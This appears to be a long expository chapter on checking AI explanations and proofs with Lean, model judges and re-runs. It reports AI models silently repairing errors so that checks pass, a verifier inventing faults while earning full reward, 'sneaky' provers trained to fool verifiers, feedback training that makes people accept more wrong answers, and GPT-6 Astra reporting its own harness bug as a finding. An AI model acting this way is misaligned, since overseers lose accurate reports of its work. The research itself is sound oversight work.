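Both proofs were valid, and more checking by Lean could not have shown which one answered Erdős's question, so people on the forum had to decide. Sothanaphan wrote the readable version last, working from a simplified Lean proof with ChatGPT's help, and checked it by hand.

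### When the formal proof is not the written one

Suppose the formal statement is exactly right. People still want to read and learn from an ordinary written proof, and may assume that Lean has checked it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, show why this can be a mistake. They start with a true claim about a cubic:

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is at least 0 whenever x ≥ −1

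They then wrote a bad proof. It says that p has a double root at −1 and a single root at 1, so that

p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)²

and that this is at least 0 because both factors are. The factorisation is wrong, as x = 0 shows: p(0) is 1, but the product is −1. The first factor is also negative for every x below 1. The double root is really at 1, which gives (x − 1)²(x + 1), and this is indeed never negative when x ≥ −1.

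They gave the bad proof to GPT-6 Astra Ultra and asked it to write the argument as a Lean proof that compiles. It returned a correct Lean proof with the correct roots. Someone who saw only that the "translation" compiled would conclude that the written proof was correct. In another example, the written proof and the Lean proof were both correct but used different arguments.

This happens because the model, using the written proof as a guide, revises its Lean proof until the kernel accepts it, and no step compares the two arguments. Repairing an error therefore counts as success, and so does replacing the whole argument. If the written proof is wrong, the model has to depart from it to succeed.

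### The Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean code

OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, is a much larger case. It establishes that solutions can blow up, meaning they stop being smooth after a finite time. OpenAI published a long paper along with Lean code that it says formalises "the results presented in" the paper. Bastounis and colleagues compared parts of the paper with the code.

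One lemma in the paper takes a smooth function F with an average of zero and finds the function G whose derivative in a certain fixed direction is F. It then bounds the size of G. Write ‖F‖ₘ for the largest value reached by F or any of its derivatives up to order m. The two versions are:

- Paper: ‖G‖ₘ ≤ constant × ‖F‖ₘ₊₄
- Lean: ‖G‖ₘ ≤ constant × ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

The Lean version uses one more derivative of F. That can only make the right-hand side larger, apart from the constant, so it is a weaker result.

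The difference comes from how the two proofs add up waves. Both break F into waves of different frequencies, and solving for G can magnify each wave by at most a constant times its frequency. Each extra derivative of F with a known bound makes the high-frequency waves smaller by a factor of their frequency. The paper uses four extra derivatives. One offsets the magnification, and the other three make the terms shrink like 1/frequency³, which is fast enough for the sum to be finite in two dimensions. The Lean proof uses one derivative to offset the magnification and four more to apply a general lemma, for a total of five.

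Because of this mismatch, the Lean theorem doesn't prove the lemma as written. The mismatch is no reason to doubt the lemma, though, since the paper's calculation is valid if its bound on the magnification holds.

The second mismatch is in a bound on the effect of pressure, which the paper uses to show that a solution is unique. The paper's bound depends on one measure of how much two velocities differ. The Lean bound also depends on how sharply that difference varies in space, and neither version is easy to derive from the other. The paper's argument relies on a theorem cited from the literature. The Lean proof uses a different argument that avoids this theorem, so the kernel never checked this step of the paper's reasoning.

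None of this casts doubt on the main theorem, which OpenAI has proved. Bastounis and colleagues say they make no claim about whether the written proof is correct. They object to treating the Lean code as a check of the paper.

How strongly a pass supports the paper depends on how likely the code was to pass if the paper was wrong. As before, a pass multiplies the odds that a candidate is good by t/f, where a good candidate is now a written proof without errors. For the cubic, a strong model will produce a Lean proof whether or not the written one is right, so t and f are both close to 1 and the pass is almost no evidence. The Navier–Stokes problem had been open for decades, and a model guided by a badly mistaken paper would probably have failed to prove the theorem. The pass is therefore good evidence that the paper's main ideas work. It is much weaker evidence for any single lemma, because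 the model could have repaired or bypassed a faulty one.

### Is faithful translation impossible?

Bastounis and colleagues also make a general argument that translating mathematics faithfully is harder than any ordinary computational problem. They imagine a textbook whose author has a list of polynomials and picks one of them, p. The author defines n* as the smallest natural number n for which

p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0

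has no solution in natural numbers x₁ to xₖ. The author then sets r = 1/(n* + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. This is trivial if r exists. But if the equation has a solution for every n, then there is no n*, and the remark is about nothing.

For example, if p is x₁ + x₂ − n, then x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 is always a solution. A carelessly written Lean version passes anyway, because Lean's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. That makes r equal to 1, and the identity holds.

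They prove that when there are at least nine unknowns, no program can decide for every polynomial whether n* exists. Even a program that could solve the halting problem, the question of whether an arbitrary program ever stops, could not do this. More elaborate definitions make the problem arbitrarily hard. They hold that a faithful translator must refuse to translate the remark when r doesn't exist, so it would have to solve all of these problems.

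The theorem is about a translator that, for every possible text, either gives a faithful translation or reports that there is none. It doesn't apply to a translator that can also report that it can't tell. Mathematicians rarely need more than this second kind of translator, since a real textbook uses a particular polynomial and should include a proof that n* exists before using it.

A translator can also formalize the remark without knowing whether n* exists, for example as "there is a smallest n with this property, and the identity holds for r = 1/(n + 1)". This statement is true if n* exists and false if it doesn't, so the hard question becomes part of the proof, and no proof will pass if n* doesn't exist. Bastounis and colleagues would not count this translation as faithful, because they want the translator to reject the defective text. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*,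 take the opposite view that a faithful translation of a wrong claim is a wrong formal claim. Their definition is more useful for checking explanations, because it leaves finding errors to the prover.

The practical warning is better supported than the general theorem. Bastounis and colleagues describe a 2026 project in which Meta reported translating 26 textbooks into Lean and using other AI models to do most of the checking for faithfulness. Meta said it had formalised 56% of the target statements in one of the books. Jack McCarthy, a member of the Lean community, looked through them and could not find one without a fatal error.

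### Checking the text one step at a time

The natural response to the cubic example is to formalise the written proof step by step and have Lean check each step as a separate claim. The first claim would be that x³ − x² − x + 1 equals (x − 1)(x + 1)² for every x. Lean can refute this with x = 0, which exposes the error. This method checks the written proof itself, whereas a search for any proof of the theorem does not.

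Formal proof can check an explanation only if the translator preserves the explanation's errors. Cornish and colleagues tested this with 12,784 steps from solutions that people had marked as free of errors. A language model altered each step to make it wrong, for example by changing a number. Eight systems translated both versions into Lean, and a proving model then tried to prove or refute every translation. If it could prove the translation of an altered step, the translator had removed the error. Cornish and colleagues call this silent correction.

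In one case, the altered version of a correct step about a number x with 3ˣ = 5 replaced 45 with 51. The translator Kimina treated x as a real number in the correct version but as a natural number in the altered one. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the wrong step became a true theorem.

All four specialised translators often corrected errors silently. General-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, did so less. Goedel, the specialised model that best kept correct steps provable, also corrected the most errors on the three harder sets of problems. Cornish and colleagues suspect that the models correct errors because their training rewards provable statements, and suggest including wrong steps in the training so that models learn to leave errors in place.

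The test gives only a lower bound on how many translations are unfaithful. A translator that turned every correct step into "0 = 0" and every wrong one into "0 = 1" would get a perfect score while discarding all the content.

Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026), in *LeanSide*, tried the stepwise approach with students in a linear algebra course. Their system divides a student's proof into minimal claims and writes each one as a Lean statement with the proof left blank. A separate component tries to prove the statements, so a claim can't be changed to make it easier to prove. Another component translates each Lean statement back into plain language without seeing what the student wrote, and the student can compare the translation with what they meant.

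Experts reviewed 137 proofs from 23 sessions. The system had unfaithfully translated 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect steps (19%). The incorrect steps, which most needed checking, were therefore about ten times as likely to change in translation.

One of the two main causes, which accounted for 12 of these 40 cases, was again a loop that runs until Lean accepts something. If a student left out a transpose, for example, and so multiplied two matrices whose sizes don't match, Lean could not express the product. The translator then got an error message, tried again and fixed the student's mistake, even though it had been told to preserve the student's meaning when it was wrong. The other main cause was a step that was vague, trivial or not really a claim, which the translator turned into a stronger claim than the student had meant.

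When the translation was faithful, the check worked well. It wrongly rejected 4% of correct steps, mostly because the prover was too weak or the student had not said what kind of object a new variable was. Only one incorrect step got through, because the system had classified it as a known fact and never tried to prove it.

Bastounis and colleagues object that if Lean is translated back into plain language, someone must check that translation too. That is true, but LeanSide makes the check easy enough for a student who can't write Lean. The students' judgements matched the experts' on 83% of the unfaithful steps and 87% of the faithful ones. However, the students were checking claims they had written themselves, so they knew what they had meant. An overseer reading a model's explanation has to work out what it means from the text alone.

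A program can do part of the comparison for longer proofs. *LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) stores each lemma's written proof next to its Lean version and rejects any change that makes the lemmas cited in the written proof differ from those used in the Lean proof. Before any proving starts, a separate AI reviewer compares the main formal statements with the originals. The system formalised seven theorems from two research papers, with 258 lemmas and theorems in all. Comparing the cited lemmas would expose a formal proof that relied on different lemmas from the written one, but could miss a different argument within the proof of a single lemma.

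### Everyday explanations

Proof assistants can also check explanations that have nothing to do with mathematics. Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2024), in *Verification and Refinement of Natural Language Explanations through LLM-Symbolic Theorem Proving*, worked on explanations of why one sentence follows from another. One of their examples goes like this:

- Premise: a smiling woman is playing the violin in front of a turquoise background.
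- Conclusion: a woman is playing an instrument.
- Explanation: a violin is an instrument.

A language model translates the premise, explanation and conclusion into logic for Isabelle, another proof assistant. The explanation becomes an axiom, and Isabelle tries to prove the conclusion from the premise and the axiom. If the proof fails, the model gets the failed step and rewrites the explanation, for up to ten rounds. The system also removes sentences that the proof doesn't need.

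The table shows the results for GPT-4 on three sets of explanations.

| Set | Sentences per explanation | Valid at first | Valid after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 1 | 36% | 84% |
| QASC | usually 2 | 12% | 55% |
| WorldTree | 1 to 16 | 2% | 37% |

The first column of percentages understates the quality of the original explanations, because many failures came from syntax errors in the translation. Even so, the method works much worse on long explanations.

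An explanation passes if the conclusion follows from the premise and the explanation together. The prover doesn't check whether the explanation is true, because it treats the explanation's sentences as axioms. The false sentence "Everyone in front of a turquoise background is playing an instrument" would also complete the proof about the violinist. Two contradictory sentences would prove any conclusion. Repair increases the risk of accepting a false explanation, because the model searches for any premise that will complete the proof.

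Later work has focused on the translation into logic. *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (2025) adds a stage that checks and corrects the logical version before the proof attempt in Isabelle. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) tests translations of ordinary text into logic with a round trip, much as Clover rebuilt docstrings from code. Neither method tests whether the premises are true.

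Many everyday explanations are also not meant as strict deductions. For example, an explanation of why a particular 28-year-old earns less than $50,000 might be that most people without a degree do. The conclusion doesn't strictly follow, so a proof assistant would reject the argument. A model asked to repair it might write that everyone without a degree earns less than $50,000. The proof would then pass, but only because a false premise had replaced a true and reasonable one. Repair is even less suitable when the overseer wants the model's real reasons, because a gap in the argument may show how the model went wrong, and repair would hide it.

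## Judgement by models and people as the check

Most explanations, such as "People without a degree mostly earn less than that", can't be run as a program or checked by a proof assistant, so a person or a model has to read and judge them. A pass shows only that one reader, with certain instructions and limited time, found the text acceptable. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI in mathematics, notes that a model's critique is a different kind of evidence from a check by the proof assistant Lean. The critique can still be good evidence, depending on what a reader can tell from the text.

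### Filtering explanations by human approval

In an early example, *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, questions with the correct answers and had it explain the answers. The questions came from CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, and SNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. One SNLI item pairs a sentence about a dog carrying an object in the snow with one about a dog asleep in its dog house. GPT-3's explanation of the contradiction was that a dog can't carry something while asleep.

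The researchers collected five explanations per question, one made by always choosing the most probable next word and four sampled at random. Three crowdworkers judged each explanation, which counted as acceptable only if all three approved. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter model to predict the crowdworkers' verdicts and used it to pick one of five explanations for each new question. The table shows how often the chosen explanation was acceptable.

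| How the explanation was chosen | CommonsenseQA | SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 30.6% | 14.7% |
| Most probable according to GPT-3 | 52.0% | 32.0% |
| Filter that reads only the explanation | 47.3% | 30.9% |
| Filter that also reads the question and answer | 59.9% | 38.7% |
| Perfect choice | 82.0% | 52.4% |

The last row is the coverage of five draws. The full filter did about twice as well as chance on CommonsenseQA and more than twice as well on SNLI, though it often missed an acceptable explanation when there was one. A filter without access to the question achieved more than half of the full filter's advantage over chance. It could respond only to features like grammar and whether the text sounds true in general.

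Acceptability is a form of plausibility, and this experiment could not have measured faithfulness. The researchers gave GPT-3 the answers to explain, because raters tended to mark down explanations of answers they disagreed with. In a separate test, GPT-3 explained answers it would not have chosen about as well as those it would have. We can therefore infer little from an approved explanation about whether GPT-3 would have given that answer, let alone why. Wiegreffe and colleagues advised against using the explanations in real applications until researchers understood this better.

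The raters also disagreed a lot. Their agreement was 0.34 on CommonsenseQA and 0.39 on SNLI, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A reward model that selects explanations, as in the maths-book experiment, is a later version of the same filter.

### Training a model to find faults

Experts agree more about whether a written proof is correct, so researchers can train a model on their verdicts to judge proofs. Shao, Luo and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek did this in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025). Their system writes proofs in ordinary mathematical language, without a proof assistant.

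They started with 17,503 contest problems and had an existing model write proofs. Experts scored a sample of these: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with small errors or gaps, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The verifier learned to read a problem and a proof, write an analysis of any faults, and end with a score. Reinforcement learning rewarded it by

1 − |verifier's score − experts' score|

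Shao and colleagues found that this reward left their verifier free to invent faults, because the reward ignores the analysis. Suppose a proof divides by a quantity that could be zero. The verifier could give the proof a score of 0, blame a nonexistent sign error in another line, and still earn the full reward. Anyone who relied on the analysis would then change a correct line and leave the real flaw in place.

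To fix this, the researchers added a second verifier that checks the criticism. Experts rated a set of analyses on whether the faults were real and justified the score, and the second verifier learned to predict those ratings. The researchers then multiplied the first verifier's reward by the second one's rating, so an invented fault lowered the reward even when the score was right. On proofs kept out of training, the average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores were as accurate as before.

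The second verifier produced both the training reward and these two averages. Part of the rise could therefore be over-optimisation, where the analyses' scores from that verifier improve more than their accuracy does.

The idea behind the second verifier is sound, though, because confirming a specific fault is easier than finding one. Someone who reads "line 12 divides by zero when n is 1" only has to look at line 12. Shao and colleagues used this to label new proofs without experts:

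1. The first verifier writes several analyses of a proof.
2. The second verifier votes several times on each analysis that reports a fault, and the fault stands if most votes confirm it.
3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score stand, the proof gets that score.
4. If no fault stands in any analysis, the proof gets a 1.
5. The researchers discard the remaining proofs or send them to experts.

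In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling completely, and the researchers found in spot checks that its labels agreed well with experts. The fourth step is the weak one, because if every analysis misses a flaw, the bad proof is labelled perfect and used for training.

### Reading every proof 64 times

For the hardest problems, the final model both generated and verified proofs. It started with a pool of 64 proofs and wrote 64 separate analyses of each. In each round, it selected the 64 proofs with the best average scores and paired each with eight of its analyses, mostly ones that reported faults. It wrote an improved proof from each pair and added it to the pool. The search stopped when a proof passed all 64 analyses, or after 16 rounds.

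Even a careless reader is useful if a text must pass all 64 of its readings. If a single reading misses a certain flaw 90% of the time, and the misses are independent, all 64 readings miss it with probability 0.9^64, or about 0.1%.

The same rule can also reject correct proofs. If each reading has a 5% chance of wrongly reporting a fault, a perfect proof passes all 64 readings only 4% of the time. At 1%, it passes 53% of the time. The strict rule is therefore practical only with a verifier that rarely reports false faults. The second verifier was meant to produce such a verifier. Repeated readings also don't help catch a flaw that the model can't recognise at all.

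Experts graded the highest-scoring proofs from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the China Mathematical Olympiad (CMO) and the Putnam competition for undergraduates in North America.

| Contest | Problems fully solved | Points |
|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| CMO 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 | 11 of 12 | 98.3% |

The first two results are at gold-medal level, and the Putnam score was 118 out of 120, while the best human contestant scored 90. The proofs of fully solved problems had passed all 64 readings. On the other problems, the model usually identified the real faults in its own proofs. The model's verdicts in these contests were therefore good predictors of the experts' verdicts.

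### Seven hundred open problems

In December 2025, a similar method had much lower precision on harder questions. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind ran an AI agent called Aletheia on the 700 Erdős problems then listed as open. Aletheia writes solutions in ordinary language and checks them with a model verifier. The verifier passed 212 solutions as possibly correct, and mathematicians then graded those. They marked 12 as ambiguous, for example because the question was open-ended, and graded the other 200 as follows.

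| Experts' verdict | Solutions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but not for the question Erdős meant | 50 | 25.0% |
| Correct for the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |

In five of the 13 cases, Aletheia pointed to a solution already in the literature. In four others, it found its own solution, but people later discovered an earlier one. The remaining four solutions appeared to be new, although two answered only part of a problem. The experts thought that none of the four would make a research paper by itself, and that some were no harder than student exercises.

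### How both results can hold

Most of the difference follows from the precision formula, because a pass is weak evidence when few candidates are good. Suppose Aletheia's verifier passed 90% of the correct solutions, counting a solution as correct even if it answered an unintended question. Then about 70 solutions would have been correct, and 63 of them would have passed. Leaving out the 12 ambiguous solutions, about 618 would have been wrong, and 137 of those, or 22%, would have passed. The table shows the precision of a verifier with these error rates for generators of different quality.

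| Share of solutions that are correct | Share of accepted solutions that are correct |
|---|---|
| 80% | 94% |
| 10% | 31% |
| 3% | 11% |

The middle row roughly matches the Erdős sweep. The top row could represent a strong model on contest problems, where the same verifier would look excellent. DeepSeek's verifier probably also accepted fewer wrong proofs because of the 64 readings.

Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) report an extreme case in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*. They had GPT-5 judge 48 proofs that a weaker OpenAI model had written for two very hard olympiad problems. All 48 were wrong, but GPT-5 accepted seven. Its accuracy was 85% (41 of 48), but its precision was zero because every proof it accepted was wrong.

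Only 21% of the 63 correct solutions answered what Erdős had asked. Base rates don't explain the other 50, because even a verifier that never accepted a flawed argument would have passed them. Most of the misreadings came from technical terms whose intended meanings are explained on the website. Aletheia hadn't been given those explanations, so it often chose another valid meaning. In other cases the website had copied a problem wrongly, or Erdős himself had misstated it. For problem 75, Aletheia solved the non-trivial version that Erdős had printed, but outside experts then established that he had intended a different one. Contest organisers remove ambiguities like these before releasing the problems.

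Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, use Lean instead of a model judge. They chose 68 Erdős problems that were still open in August 2026, for their interest and difficulty, and gave each AI system a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them. If only 3% of a generator's written proofs were correct, a judge like the one in the table would accept eight incorrect proofs for every correct one.

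### Errors that the judge shares with the generator

Model judges often respond to how a proof looks. Mahdavi and colleagues examined a large public set of proofs that people had marked as correct or incorrect, and wrote a simple rule to predict the marks. The rule marks a proof as incorrect if the problem contains the word "triangle". Otherwise, it marks the proof as correct only if the proof contains a row of three dashes. The rule was right 65% of the time, compared with 61% for GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. It works because models often got geometry wrong, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the correct proofs, use dashes to separate sections.

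A judge that learns from such data can pick up the same shortcuts. When Mahdavi and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model to judge proofs, its precision on a separate set of contest proofs rose from 23% to 54%. But on problems where they could compare its verdicts with known final answers, precision went from 60% to 63%, which is within the margin of error. They suspect the model mostly learned to notice missing justifications and other signs of a poor proof, and did not get much better at following the mathematics.

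The instructions matter a great deal too. Before training, the same model had a precision of 18% with a general-purpose prompt and 58% with a strict one written for proofs. It accepted 87% of the correct proofs with the strict prompt and nearly all of them with the general one.

More votes may not help, because the votes can share the same errors. GPT-5's mistakes on the 48 wrong proofs persisted when the researchers took a majority of five verdicts, and even when they put a correct solution in the prompt.

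Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, gives examples of such mistakes in research mathematics. He collected 21 proofs that experts had judged, 10 of them invalid. A model that read each proof as a whole caught 8 of the 10. The two it missed contained rigorous-looking but false claims about mathematics that was not very familiar to the model.

Sun then had an agent go through each proof and write out every step in more detail. For each fact it used, the agent had to record whether the fact came from the proof itself, outside literature or trivial background knowledge. To mark a step as flawed, it had to name a specific error and then examine that error again. If it could neither verify nor refute a step after repeated attempts, it rejected the proof. This method rejected all 10 invalid proofs but failed to verify 3 of the 11 valid ones.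 One of those three relied on a convention that specialists leave unstated, that certain groups are linear, which the agent did not assume.

That tradeoff is good for an overseer worried about false positives, though 21 proofs are too few to measure how good. Mahdavi and colleagues also tried a simpler method of judging proofs step by step. Precision rose, but the judge rejected so many correct proofs that its overall accuracy fell.

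A model may also favour its own work when judging, since Kim and colleagues found that models tend to accept wrong answers that they would have given themselves. If a model picks the best of a hundred of its own explanations and favours them all equally, this bias does not change which one it picks. But the bias matters if the model compares its explanation with a person's, or if it accepts every explanation above a fixed score, because bad explanations can then pass.

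*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), in which the research group Epoch AI tested models on its own work, shows how an error can pass from an experiment into the explanation of its results. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and gave them too little room to write their answers, so 22% of the runs returned none. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The real cause was visible in the unfinished runs, but a judge who read only the report would find a clear result with a number attached.

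### When a model criticises its own explanation

In self-critique, the model that writes an explanation also judges it. Wang and Atanasova (2025) argue in *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* that this suits faithfulness especially well, because only the model has access to its own reasoning. They had four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answer questions, explain their answers, then revise the explanations three times in response to feedback.

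They measured faithfulness by adding a random adjective or adverb to each question, as in the "greyish" example. The table shows how often the explanation left out an added word that had changed the answer, averaged over the models and three sets of questions.

| Feedback | Unfaithful explanations |
|---|---|
| None | 54.8% |
| None, but choosing the most typical of 20 samples | 49.7% |
| The model's own written critique | 47.6% |
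| Five words that the model rates as most important | 37.2% |
| Five words that received the most attention inside the model | 36.0% |

Written self-critique helped only slightly more than sampling 20 explanations and choosing the one closest in meaning to the rest. For one model on one set of questions, it made the explanations slightly worse.

The lists of words to consider including helped much more, but part of the gain has little to do with self-knowledge. The test checks whether an explanation contains a particular added word, so an explanation that copies the list will pass if that word is on it. The revised explanations were also longer, which gave the word more chances to appear. Length can't account for all of the gain, though, because written critiques produced the longest explanations and the smallest improvement.

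The near tie between the last two rows suggests that these models can often name the words that mattered when asked directly, even though they leave them out of their explanations. The evidence is limited to small models and a single test. *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023), which introduced the test, describes it as an incomplete measure because it checks only whether an explanation gives the reason for a changed prediction.

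DeepSeek's experience is a further reason for caution. When Shao and colleagues asked their generator to write a proof and assess it in the same reply, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. They fixed this by changing the reward to

0.76 × score of the proof + 0.24 × score of the self-assessment

The self-assessment scores well only if it gives the same score as the verifier and describes the faults accurately. A generator that writes a worthless proof receives a reward of 0 if it claims the proof is perfect and 0.24 if it accurately admits the failure. A correct proof with an accurate assessment receives 1, so the generator is rewarded much more for solving the problem than for admitting failure. After training, the proofs the generator scored highest were clearly better than its average proof, at least according to the verifier.

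This worked because experts can tell whether a proof is flawed, and the verifier had learned from their labels. Experts can't label whether an explanation gives a model's real reasons, so feedback on faithfulness would have to come from measurements of the model. *FaithLM* (2026) does something similar, repeatedly revising explanations to raise a faithfulness score based on interventions, but optimising any such score brings back the risk of over-optimisation.

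### Making text easier for people to check

Another approach is to train the generator to write text that a weaker reader can judge. In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI did this with school-level maths problems. They trained a small verifier to predict whether a solution was correct, and a larger model to write solutions in one of two roles. In both roles, the larger model was rewarded when the verifier rated its solution as likely to be correct, but the solution had to be correct in the "helpful" role and wrong in the "sneaky" role. They alternated between training the verifier on both kinds of solution and training the larger model against the improved verifier.

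During training, the verifier became harder to fool. People with little time, who had played no part in the training, also became better at judging the helpful solutions. But they became worse at judging the sneaky ones, which shows how well the same method can teach a model to mislead. Training for legibility also improved the model's accuracy less than training it only to be correct.

The method needs problems with known answers, because without them nobody can tell which solutions are sneaky. It helps readers spot errors in an argument, but it doesn't help them tell whether the argument gives the model's real reasons.

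Models can become persuasive even when nobody trains them to be sneaky. Also in 2024, Wen and colleagues studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way of training a model to give replies that people prefer. People had a few minutes per item to judge the model's answers to questions about long texts and its programs for coding problems. After this training, the model was no better at the tasks, but the share of its wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on the texts and 18 on the programs.

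In the precision formula, f had gone up while p stayed the same, so an approval was weaker evidence of correctness than before. An overseer who had measured the reviewers' error rates only on the untrained model would have missed this. The models in both studies are old, but f still needs to be measured again after each round of training for any generator that learns from its judges.

Expert readers with plenty of time make mistakes and disagree as well. For the public set of proofs that the "triangle" rule predicted, human markers had an estimated accuracy of 90.4%. In the Erdős sweep, five mathematicians graded Aletheia's first solution to problem 1051, which relied on "standard comparison theorems" for an important step. Four accepted this, but one thought it was not rigorous enough and marked the solution wrong. They still disagreed after discussing it, so Feng and colleagues published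 a solution from a different run.

That disagreement was about how much detail a proof needs, so a fuller proof could settle it, but a longer reply about degrees and wages would not show whether the income model had used the degree.

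## Counterfactual explanations checked by re-running the model

A counterfactual explanation gives a changed input on which the model is said to answer differently, such as "With a bachelor's degree, the prediction would have been over $50,000." An overseer can test this explanation by running the income model on the changed input. The model being explained is therefore also the verifier, and it receives only the changed input, not the explanation.

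### Validity and minimality

A counterfactual explanation is a changed input that is meant to get a different answer from the model. It is valid if the model's answer differs from its original one when it gets the changed input in a fresh conversation. The fresh conversation matters because *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025) shows that a model's answer to the changed input depends heavily on whether its original prediction and the request for a counterfactual are still in the conversation.

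The explanation is minimal if no input closer to x would also change the answer. In Mayne and colleagues' medical example, a model predicts a high risk of heart disease for a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135, and explains that it would have predicted a low risk at 110. Suppose that is true, but 132 would also have changed the prediction to low. The explanation is valid, yet a doctor who relied on it would think the patient was much further from the threshold than he is.

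Minimality needs a measure of distance. Mayne and colleagues use Gower's distance, which divides the change in each feature by that feature's full range and then averages over the features. Their income task has ages from 17 to 96 and 24 levels of education, so the distance between two people is

½ × (difference in age / 79 + difference in education level / 23)

The distance runs from 0 for identical people to 1 for people at opposite extremes of every feature. A bachelor's degree is five levels above a high-school diploma, so moving from the diploma to the degree, with nothing else changed, gives a distance of 0.11. Raising only the age by 17 years gives almost the same distance.

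### What a flip establishes

Checking validity usually takes one re-run, and few checks on explanations give such an exact result. This is because validity is a claim about the model's answer to one stated input, and the re-run produces that answer.

The exception is sampling noise. Suppose the model answers "over $50,000" only 10% of the time for some edited person. A single re-run will then wrongly pass that edit one time in ten, and a filter that checks ten such edits with one re-run each has a 65% chance of accepting at least one. If the overseer re-runs each edit five times and takes the majority answer, that chance drops to about 8%.

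If the edit doesn't change the prediction, the model's explanation of its own behaviour is wrong. If the prediction does change, some of the edit may still have been unnecessary. For example, turning a 28-year-old into a 45-year-old with a doctorate might change the prediction when the age alone would have been enough and the doctorate had no effect. The changed prediction also doesn't show what the model would do for a different person, or how it got from the age to the answer.

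### How far models overshoot

Mayne and colleagues measured both properties by making the set of possible inputs small enough to search completely. The income task had 1,920 possible people. A house price task had 1,600 houses, described by area, bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, which the model had to price above or below $1.5 million. A heart disease task had 1,936 patients, described by age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol. They collected each model's prediction for every input in all three tasks, which gave them its full decision boundary, the line between inputs that get one answer and those that get the other.

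For every input, they then asked each model to revise the data so that its own answer would change. The excess distance of a valid edit is how much further the edit lies from the original than the closest input that flips the answer. The seven models were Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, two DeepSeek-R1 models, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. The table gives averages over the seven.

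| Task | Request | Valid | Excess distance of valid edits | Exactly minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Any edit | 97% | 0.13 | 9% |
| Income | Smallest edit | 36% | 0.02 | 18% |
| House prices | Any edit | 96% | 0.36 | 0.04% |
| House prices | Smallest edit | 20% | 0.03 | 12% |
| Heart disease | Any edit | 98% | 0.36 | 0.1% |
| Heart disease | Smallest edit | 27% | 0.02 | 14% |

When the request didn't mention the size of the edit, o3's edits were always valid, but they overshot by 0.16 on income, 0.42 on house prices and 0.50 on heart disease. On the income task, 0.16 is equivalent to a difference of about 25 years in age. When o3 had to turn a cheaper house into one above $1.5 million, in 46% of cases it chose the largest house in the data, which has 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors.

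A filter that checks only validity would accept that house on the first draw. The overseer would learn that the model classifies the biggest possible house as expensive, which they could have guessed, but not where its threshold lies. The verifier correctly confirms the tested property, that the edit flips the prediction. But the target property is a useful account of the boundary, and an extreme edit always passes without providing one.

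When asked for the smallest edit, the models failed in the opposite way. They changed too little, and most of their edits didn't change the prediction. An overseer can't tell this from the wording of an edit, so one who didn't re-run the model would form false beliefs about it.

### Why models miss their own boundary

The pattern held when the researchers changed the distance measure, reworded the request in 20 ways and sampled with more randomness. They also looked for its cause.

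Rewording the income question in 50 ways tested whether Llama 3.3 70B's boundary moves between runs, which would leave no stable boundary to describe. Its predictions were steady except in a narrow band around the boundary, and 91.4% of its invalid edits stayed invalid under all 50 wordings.

Difficulty working out Gower's distance can't explain all of the failures, though some models do struggle with it. When asked which of four houses was closest to a given one, Llama was right 72% of the time. But o3 was right every time and the two DeepSeek models almost every time, and those three models' smallest edits still usually failed.

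The models don't seem to predict their own answers when they choose an edit. The researchers read 30 of the larger DeepSeek model's reasoning traces and found no attempt to work out how it would answer the edited question. It reasoned about house prices in general, or about the decision boundary of some other model. They then gave it a six-step plan to propose an edit, imagine receiving it in a new conversation, predict its own answer and adjust. Validity on house prices rose only from 21.4% to 23.3%, and the model's predictions were often wrong. Mayne and colleagues suggest this is unsurprising, because ordinary training never rewards a model for predicting its own answers in another conversation.

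These models are from 2025 or earlier, and later ones may do better. But the model imagines the re-runs in the six-step plan's filter, and an overseer can actually run them instead.

### Filtering edits for the income example

To illustrate with invented answers, suppose the overseer asks for several edits to the record of the 28-year-old with a high-school diploma and re-runs the income model on each edited record.

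| Edited person | Distance from the original | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 31, high-school diploma | 0.02 | Under $50,000 |
| 38, high-school diploma | 0.06 | Over $50,000 |
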